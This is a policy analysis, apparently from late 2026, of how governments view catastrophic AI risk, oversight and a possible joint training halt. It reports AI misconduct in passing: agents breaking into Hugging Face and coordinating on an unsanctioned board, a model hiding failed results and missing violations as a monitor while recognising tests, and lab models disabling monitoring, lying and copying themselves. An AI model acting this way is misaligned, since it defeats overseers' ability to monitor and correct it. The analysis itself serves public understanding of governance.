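Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, said people had called it the "AI election" for a reason. He cited the group's own poll, in which 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. A more cautious analysis in Transformer that month, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, said that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong legislation had become much more likely.

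Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses, so the president's assessment of AI risk counts most in Washington for now. A foreign government deciding whether to rely on the United States would have to consider how long that will last, because Congress could pass a law he dislikes and a new president takes office in January 2029.

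### China: the most alarming texts are not the most authoritative

Xi's statements carry the most weight in China, but they are also the vaguest. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he called for shared rules and technical standards. In Washington on 24 September, he said both countries had a responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", ABC News reported. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he asked the two governments to coordinate against AI's "security risks" and again to keep it under human control.

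None of this commits China to a view about catastrophe. Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so "security risks" could mean a runaway model, a cyber-attack or a chatbot that discusses banned subjects. "Human control" is equally ambiguous. It could reflect the fear of losing control of AI that worries Western researchers, or the ruling party's desire to control every important technology.

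*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), a November essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, is far more specific. According to the essay, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI's abilities) could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

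Officials read Qiushi to learn which ideas the leadership finds acceptable, so they can infer from the essay that it is safe to discuss extinction. But an essay in a party journal is closer to a permitted opinion than to a national assessment. This one contains no orders, and its publication does not prove that Xi agrees with every line.

The Chinese government's technical documents have included similar fears for longer. In September 2024, a national committee on cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework that listed risks including AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions are guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

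The first framework also helps explain why China did not sign the Seoul statement. Within four months of the Seoul summit, a Chinese committee had listed some of the behaviour that worried the ministers there, such as self-copying. This makes it less likely that China objected to the substance of the statement, and more likely that it objected to signing alongside the other countries or to a commitment it had not helped to design.

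China's economic planning agency could turn some of this into binding rules. On 3 November 2026 it said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026), from the Chinese outlet ifeng. This is promising because such standards could cover training, while China's main existing power is to suspend a public AI service over its content. But the agency has only announced future rules, and much will depend on whether officials write them to address catastrophic risk or ordinary product safety.

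The same agency coordinates China's campaign to spread AI through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, rising to more than 90% by 2030. Chinese companies are also trying to replace American chips with their own. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said these companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could legally buy.

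A government can want both safety rules and rapid adoption, as most do with cars or medicines. China's pursuit of both suggests that its leaders think they can manage the danger while continuing to build AI. They would find it hard to justify the adoption targets if they believed the Qiushi essay's worst case was likely and close.

### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi's visit to Washington produced the first AI agreement between the two governments in Trump's second term. The White House gave its account in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Sentinel's *Trump, Xi Agree to Establish Bilateral Communication Channel for AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the passage on AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published a list of eight agreed points, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), in which AI is seventh.

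| Subject | White House | Xinhua (translated) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agreed to establish an AI dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a communication channel for SI incidents | Agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents |
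| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The accounts match almost word for word on substance, which is reassuring because governments often describe the same meeting in incompatible ways. The difference between "established" and "agreed to establish" probably means little. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials had already held talks on AI a few days earlier, which may be why both sides called the November session the "next" one.

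The two governments disagree about what to call AI. During the week of the visit, Trump announced that American documents would call it "super intelligence", because he said "artificial" makes it sound "fake". The White House presented this as something Xi had accepted. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American choice, and Xinhua's English report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

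Trump's choice of word matters because researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is meant to prevent such AI. As Washington now uses the term, a ban on super intelligence would cover all AI, including spam filters, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" may never address superintelligence in the researchers' sense. Negotiators could avoid this problem by defining what they want to restrict in terms of computing power or specific abilities, but a politician who wants to mock the idea of a halt now has an easy way to do it.

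#### The incident channel

Before the summit, Bessent said that Washington had proposed the channel as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, SecurityWeek reported. Some people compared it to the Cold War telephone line between Washington and Moscow.

It is unclear what either side would use the channel for. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

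A broad reading of "incident" would have required the White House to tell Beijing about the Hugging Face break-in at once, while the agents were perhaps still active. A narrower reading, in which an incident must endanger the other country, would have allowed it to stay silent. A government that fears embarrassment or the loss of secrets will prefer the narrower reading, so the other government will learn of a dangerous model only after it has crossed a border.

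Even a good communication channel between the United States and China would only give both governments the same evidence sooner. That would still be useful, because a government that wanted others to mirror its halt order would need to explain the order within hours. So far, the two countries have had no dedicated channel for such explanations about AI.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Trump said he and Xi "didn't spend that much time talking about" AI.

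### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). It is less clear whether officials held the promised round of the AI dialogue.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would help with a halt, because two governments that test models in the same way are more likely to agree about what a bad result means, even if they never agree how likely a catastrophe is.

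The accounts published afterwards do not mention any such exchange. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. In the same interview, he described the scope first as "any military decisions" and then as major military operations. The second description is much narrower, since it leaves out the thousands of small decisions, such as where to point a sensor, that armed forces may well want to automate.

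Xinhua's account of the meeting, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not include a military agreement. In it, Xi speaks of guarding against AI's security risks and of human control in general, and Trump calls for cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". China may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since Xi and President Biden reached a narrower understanding in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But for now the claim of a wider agreement rests on one American official's description.

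A military rule of this kind would also not restrict AI development. It limits what armed forces may let a model do, so a laboratory could comply with it while training a model that nobody knew how to control.

The two countries were still competing over AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that the American lead was the best defence against the use of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyber-attacks. A fourth meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

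### Is it all self-interest?

A sceptic could explain both governments' statements by their positions in the AI race. On this view, the US president says the danger is a hoax because his country is ahead, while Chinese leaders and journal writers talk about shared danger and common rules because China is behind and such rules would mostly constrain the country ahead. The statements would then not be evidence that either country has assessed the risk, and better science would not change them.

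The American half of this argument is easy to make because Trump himself cites the US lead in AI, often while calling the risk a hoax. It is also convenient for him to believe that people who want to slow AI development are trying to help China. But a joint halt would not necessarily hurt the leading country. If both sides stopped training today, and each could verify that the other had stopped, the United States would keep the better models and most of the chips. A president who cared only about the lead might at least be interested in such a deal. He could still refuse if he expected America's advantage in chips to widen the lead, or if he thought China would cheat.

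The administration's actions also suggest that at least some of its officials take the danger seriously. It set up the testing system over the objections of its own AI enthusiasts, and it proposed the incident channel. Neither step slows American companies much, however, so both are compatible with protecting a lead.

Much supports the sceptical reading of China. Beijing has long wanted a larger say in how the world governs technology, and alarm about AI gives it a respectable reason to ask for one. Xi has also asked only for things that require nothing specific of China. However, some of the strongest language appears where it would do little to influence Americans. Qiushi, where some of it appeared, is read mainly by party officials, and a standards committee's technical framework included a passage on AI seizing control two years before the Washington summit. If China only wanted to slow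 a rival, it would make more sense to put those passages in Xi's speeches than in guidance for Chinese companies.

A joint halt would not obviously suit China, either. It would stop the United States from pulling further ahead, but leave China in second place, with inspectors in its data centres. A country that is behind should most want the leader to slow down alone. Xi has not asked for that in these statements, though he would have little reason to expect Trump to agree.

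Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes strong joint action very difficult. Her account seems more accurate than a purely cynical one. Self-interest probably explains which risks each government mentions, and how much it emphasizes them, more than it explains what its officials believe.

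An offer by either government to stop some kind of training if the other did the same, under inspection, would reveal more about their motives than another year of speeches. If China were only trying to slow the United States, it would have to accept foreign inspectors or back down. The United States would have to explain why it refused a deal that preserved its lead, if staying ahead was all it cared about.

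## What do Britain, the European Union and other American partners say?

Britain, the European Union and other American partners have few frontier developers, but a lasting halt would need the cooperation of most of these governments. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make much of the memory used with those chips, and Gulf states are trying to attract developers.

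In September 2026 the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, backed an American text that favours rules for demonstrated harms over rules for hypothetical ones. Britain supported the text, but less than three months later its prime minister asked the G20 to agree on guardrails against a danger that is still largely predicted rather than demonstrated.

### Parliament asks for a ban

The first pressure on British ministers came from Parliament. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She noted that the agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and asked what rules required companies to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

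She also asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who was taking a lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Nothing suggests that Clifford shaped the government's later warnings, but a foreign government that wanted to discount them could cite ties like his.

On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. "Superintelligence" here is used in the researchers' sense, not the new American one. Sobel used a procedure that lets backbenchers argue briefly for a new law, and such bills seldom pass without ministers' support.

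Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. They came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others, and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. That autumn, Narayan complained of "doomerism".

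Unlike the EU's powers over general-purpose models, Sobel's ban would cover development. But it would achieve little on its own. Nobody has built superintelligence, so the law would need a workable test for when a developer was getting too close, such as the limits on training computation that Scher and colleagues propose. Google could also move the work abroad. The parliamentarians seem to have anticipated this, since they also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement and build "a coalition of the willing".

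Burnham rejected the ban but still sought a global deal on AI, and by 22 September he was presenting Britain as an honest broker for one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He warned about unconstrained AI in his first speech to the United Nations, and on the same trip he met Trump, who praised him (Lawless, 2026, *Trump praises new British PM Andy Burnham but slams UK deal*). The visit also produced an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Chinese officials may doubt that a country with such a partnership can be an honest broker.

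### The "tipping point"

In late November a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes the tipping point as the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction (recursive self-improvement), in ways that people may not understand or be able to control.

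The cyberattack is evidence of a different danger, which is people misusing AI. Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), though his office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested this. He also said there were more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If he is right, such misuse is becoming more common, which is alarming but doesn't make it much more likely that AI will escape human control.

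Burnham had changed his own mind quickly. He admitted he had needed persuading to give AI its own minister in the cabinet, and he called it "unbelievable" how much more prominent the issue had become since he took office in July. Some of his more technically minded colleagues mocked that remark on WhatsApp, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico. But his change of mind shows that a leader's view of AI can change within four months, so today's stated views are a poor guide to what governments will think when they consider a halt.

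Narayan's tone changed too. Barker (2026) noted in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". His advice was about cyberattacks, so he may still have thought fears of losing control were overdone.

### The AI Security Institute's letter

Burnham took his main argument from the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, made it in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. The institute released the letter the next day at Burnham's request.

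The directors say there are "no known methods" for ensuring that an AI model always acts as its developers intend. They add that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows they will work on much more capable systems. Companies are also using AI to build their next models, so the directors say recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". AI systems could therefore take over more of AI development, and speed it up, just as people become less able to monitor them.

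In a passage that Burnham read to MPs, the directors say they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The directors are far more confident in the premises than in this conclusion. A critic could refute the claim about "no known methods" by producing one that works, but nobody has. Companies can measure the growing use of AI in research. The conclusion is a forecast, which the directors hedge with "highly uncertain" and "could", and they give no probability or date. Governments with very different thresholds for a halt could therefore accept the whole statement, as they could with the Bletchley Declaration.

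The directors wrote of "potentially significant consequences for harm", which is milder than the Bletchley signatories' description of the possible harm as "catastrophic". But their letter adds an account of how control might fail and suggests that the danger is getting closer. Earlier British texts were less urgent. A House of Lords Library briefing from before the autumn said experts agreed that AI systems could not yet undermine human control. It also quoted AISI's December 2025 judgement that some of the abilities needed to evade control were improving.

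#### The evidence in the letter

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind the argument. In September, OpenAI valued its research agents' usage at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding pay in shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

OpenAI's figure is the weaker evidence because it measures how much the company uses its agents rather than what they achieve. Anthropic's figure is more relevant, and its steep rise over six months is good reason to think the work is changing quickly. However, Anthropic said in September that people supervised the work, so on this evidence the company was moving towards recursive self-improvement but had not reached it.

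AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, and found that it hid failed results from reviewers. When the model acted as the reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it read, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

Nobody can read everything that thousands of AI agents do, so developers will probably rely on AI to monitor them. A reviewer that misses a fifth of known violations cannot safely replace a person. Oddly, the extra information made the reviewer worse at the job, possibly because the written reasoning contained excuses for the violations and the reviewer accepted them.

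In 85% of runs the model suspected it was being tested. If models behave better when they think they are being tested, tests will make them look safer than they are. A sceptic could instead argue that a model that has spotted a test may treat it as a game, so its bad behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Two governments could therefore reach different assessments from the same result, and better tests of the same kind might not settle the disagreement.

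The letter is persuasive that oversight of AI is unreliable today, but its evidence on how soon people might lose control, or how bad that would be, is much weaker. The directors' phrase "highly uncertain" therefore fairly describes what they know, but it also makes it easy for any government that dislikes the letter's conclusion to set it aside.

### Four guardrails, none of them a halt

Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when he hosts their summit in November 2027. He proposed four guardrails:

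- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

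None of these guardrails would require anyone to stop training a model. Those on openness and independent checks would give governments that later wanted a halt better evidence and more people able to judge it. The ability to intervene would let a developer switch off a misbehaving system, but the guardrail does not require the developer to do so or to hold back the next model.

The first guardrail could nevertheless become a halt if governments took it literally. AISI's directors say nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. If the compact barred developers from training any frontier model that could not meet the guardrail, they would have to stop training such models now. Burnham has not drawn that conclusion and presumably means the guardrail as an aim.

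AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 summit, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The standards would create something like a shared halt threshold if they required a developer to stop training when its model fails. A list of good practices would leave each government to set its own threshold.

The timetable does not match the urgency of the warning. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act, but he hopes to have a signed agreement that month. Anthropic's figure rose from under 1% to 26% in half a year, and the Manchester summit is almost a year away.

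At home, Burnham announced that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the government is putting another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. None of this would give ministers the power to stop a dangerous model. They want an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

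This order is defensible, because a British law that no other country copied might only drive developers away. But it means Britain is asking other governments to accept controls that it has not yet imposed on itself. Burnham's offer to share AISI's expertise with other countries may do more for a future halt than the compact, because a government that can run the tests itself does not have to rely on Britain's results.

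### Washington had already answered

Coverage of Burnham's proposal relied on Trump's earlier remarks for the American position. ABC News quoted a September post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". It also reported that the American testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

Trump's officials had also worked to prevent an agreement like Burnham's. Before G20 ministers met in North Carolina at the start of September, a White House official said the United States would ask them not to create new institutions for governing AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. That request complicates a coordinated halt, because someone has to check that everyone has stopped. Existing bodies could perhaps do it, but none has the staff or authority today.

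The ministers largely agreed. All G20 members, including China and Russia, backed principles that favour existing regulators and rules for "demonstrated harms rather than hypothetical risks", in the words of TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. Under the principles, governments should also weigh the drawbacks of delaying new products, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). In a companion text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), the ministers wrote about productivity, small businesses and jobs.

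A government that followed these principles strictly could not join a halt in time to prevent a loss of control, because the harm would have to happen first. The principles are not law, and a minister could argue that a model caught hiding its failures is already a demonstrated risk, but hiding results in a test is only a warning sign. Burnham's tipping point is the sort of hypothetical risk that his government had agreed to treat as secondary. Trump will ask G20 leaders to adopt the principles formally at the December summit in Florida, for which AISI is preparing its standards.

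Enikos mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements inside the British government as obstacles to the compact. It adds that Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who brought the G20 together to strengthen financial regulation after the crash of 2008. Brown's case was easier to make because the leaders had just watched banks fail, while Burnham is asking leaders to act before a crisis happens.

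China might find the compact's main principle easy to accept. Burnham wants humans to "always retain control over AI systems", and Xi said something very similar in Washington in September. But the principle commits governments to little until they say what they would give up to keep control. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of both the United States and China.

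### The European Union: a cautious law and quieter leaders

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, once spoke about AI more starkly than Burnham has. In her State of the Union speech in September 2023, she quoted a statement by researchers and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Her later remarks have focused more on investment and budgets. At the Paris summit in February 2025 she said that AI had to be safe, but her main announcement was a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment. At a conference on the EU budget that May, she said the Commission now expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, rather than around 2050 as it once had. She used this forecast to argue for a more flexible budget, although it was also a good argument for caution.

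No Commission leader seems to have made a statement in 2026 comparable to Burnham's. A more typical worry is that Europe is falling behind. The Straits Times reported an EU envoy's warning that Europe has only 12 to 18 months to catch up in AI.

As in China, the EU's technical documents are more specific and more alarming about AI risk than its leaders' recent speeches. The voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025 names loss of control as a risk that developers of the most powerful models should assess, alongside biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

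The EU still appears concerned about AI risk, even though it has postponed parts of its AI Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July delayed the duties for "high-risk" AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties cover uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which matter far more for catastrophic risk, began in August 2026 as planned, and by December it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

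The delay is therefore better evidence of how EU leaders respond when safety rules seem to threaten competitiveness than of how dangerous they think frontier AI is. Companies would have found the high-risk duties a nuisance, but a halt could put some of them out of business, so a government that gave way on the duties may well hesitate over a halt.

The EU also backed the G20 principles, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the EU's own law, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess dangers before they harm anyone.

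### Partners that have mostly spoken through joint texts

Japan, South Korea, Canada, India, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed the Seoul statement in May 2024, so each has accepted that a model able to evade human oversight could pose a severe risk. None appears to have published its own view of the Manchester Compact, but their other statements give some idea of how they might respond to a request for a halt.

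Japan has the longest record on AI risk. When it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023, the members issued a code of conduct that asked developers to look out for models that copy themselves or train other models. This was an early description of the process that now worries AISI. But Japan's 2025 AI law is mainly meant to promote the technology.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired a debate on AI at the UN Security Council in September 2025. He compared AI to a tiger cub that could grow up to devour people or become a lovable companion, depending on how people raise it. The comparison treats the danger as serious but suggests developing AI carefully rather than halting its development.

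Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that the country would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that the economy could benefit from AI. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 went further by adopting the principle of "innovation over restraint". The principle was meant for ordinary regulation, but an Indian minister could quote it to refuse a halt.

The views of the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates are harder to determine, because neither belongs to the G20 and neither seems to have made a recent statement of its own about catastrophic risk. Their positions matter because the Dutch government, which licenses exports of ASML's machines, could help to enforce a halt, and the Emirates could undermine one by hosting developers who wanted to carry on. Saudi Arabia could also host such developers, and as a G20 member it has backed the American principles.

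Most of these governments are more concerned with getting access to AI than with its dangers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes more than 1,500 written submissions collected before one of the international AI meetings of summer 2026. Governments were the only type of participant to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most others put safety first. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in China, the Washington Examiner reported. A country that hopes to receive AI from the United States or China has little reason to offend either supplier by calling for a halt.

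Some partners are developing their own ability to assess the risk. Britain's AI Security Institute deepened its partnership with Australia's AI Safety Institute in May 2026, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. If the British institute's testers ever recommended a halt, Australian and German colleagues who already knew their methods could check the evidence faster than most.

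The latest public positions, as of early December 2026, look like this:

| Government | Latest stated view | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI has harmful elements that need careful management, but global rules must not stifle it | November 2026 | EconoTimes |
| China | Countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control | 19 November 2026 | Xinhua |
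| Britain | AI is nearing a dangerous tipping point, and the G20 should agree on four guardrails | 30 November 2026 | Prime Minister's Office |
| European Union | Rules should focus on demonstrated harms (joint G20 text) | 2 September 2026 | TechRepublic |
| Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, Saudi Arabia | The same joint G20 text; no later statement known | 2 September 2026 | TechRepublic |
| Netherlands, United Arab Emirates | A model that evades human oversight could pose a severe risk (joint Seoul text); no later statement of their own known | May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement |

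## Why do governments draw different conclusions from much the same evidence?

Britain's prime minister and the American president ended November 2026 far apart on AI, yet their governments get much of their evidence from the same sources. Britain's AISI publishes free testing software called Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, works with AISI, belongs to a consortium run by the American standards agency, and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

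Governments that share tools and testers could still disagree for several reasons. Some may have evidence that others cannot see. The evidence may be ambiguous, or countries may differ in how cautious they tend to be. A government may also favor a conclusion because it suits its interests.

### The report that almost everyone has

The main shared evidence is the report series that governments commissioned at Bletchley. About 30 people led by Yoshua Bengio wrote the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a full draft to a panel nominated by governments, a group of senior scientists, campaign groups, and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The government nominees gave only technical advice, and the writers decided what to accept.

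Governments could not veto any sentence in Bengio's report, but they did not have to endorse any either, so they can ignore it without contradicting themselves. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the United Nations' climate reports line by line, which makes the summaries slow to produce but harder for governments to disown later.

Twenty-nine countries nominated someone to the panel, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The countries include China, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States. Many American scientists took part, so the gap is in official backing rather than expertise.

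According to Bengio and colleagues, people would lose control of AI only if the systems were able to undermine human control, they tended to use their abilities that way, and people deployed them where they had the chance.

The systems of the time were judged to lack the necessary abilities. In laboratory experiments, models had switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. One had copied to new servers what researchers presented as its own code. But AI agents still lost track of long tasks and coped badly with surprises. The length of task they could manage alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

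Experts interpret this record very differently. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The dispute appears to stem from different expectations about how capable future systems will be, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. These are forecasts, so two experts could agree on every test result to date and still disagree about the risk.

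The report also soon became outdated. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't include the break-in at Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents entered in July 2026. A minister who quotes its line that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" is repeating a judgement about models that developers have since replaced several times.

Two ministers wrote forewords, and neither dwelt on catastrophe. Britain's Kanishka Narayan wrote about trust, adoption and prosperity and did not use the word "risk". India's Ashwini Vaishnaw praised thresholds for dangerous capabilities but tied safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power. Ten months later Narayan's government was the most openly alarmed of any major power, so his foreword was a poor indication of how Britain would later interpret the evidence.

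### Do some governments see more than others?

Funding does not determine which government has the most access to AI models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that AISI has about eight times the budget of the American testing centre, and that Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. But the leading developers are American, and AISI sees their unreleased models only because the companies allow it.

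In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AISI until American agencies had tested them. An official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the request was also made because "they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1. The administration dropped the request after 17 days. In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of a legal right to test models among ten gaps in British AI safety.

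China is worse placed to study American models. Chinese developers increasingly publish their models for anyone to download, so American testers can examine them freely. The leading American companies keep theirs closed, and Stan notes that earlier in 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Most other governments must also judge the most advanced American models from public versions and published reports.

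#### What METR saw at Anthropic

Even testers who get inside a company may be unable to pass on what they learn. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

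METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main published support is an index of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

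Such an acceleration would be a step towards recursive self-improvement. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive, and a safety-minded one if faster rivals add to the danger, but it means other governments cannot fully check the conclusion.

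Redactions can change what an official concludes from a report, as Anthropic's August risk report shows. The public version put the effect of AI on the company's research at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied 1.97. Both versions are accurate, but an official with only the public one could easily have assumed a figure well below two.

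Access to unreleased models can also lead governments to different conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once internal models are included. A government without access to them could therefore reason well from the evidence it had and still be less alarmed.

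Unequal access to American frontier models explains some of the disagreement, but governments with better access are not consistently more alarmed. The US government has the best access, and its president is the most dismissive. Britain lost access for part of the autumn and became more alarmed soon afterwards. Chinese officials, who have the least access, have published some of the most specific warnings about AI seizing control. Access may do more to explain the division inside Washington, where some of the officials who work with unreleased models have been more cautious than Trump, though they may have taken those jobs because they were already concerned.

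Sharing all the evidence would not resolve the disagreement between governments. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

### One result, two forecasts

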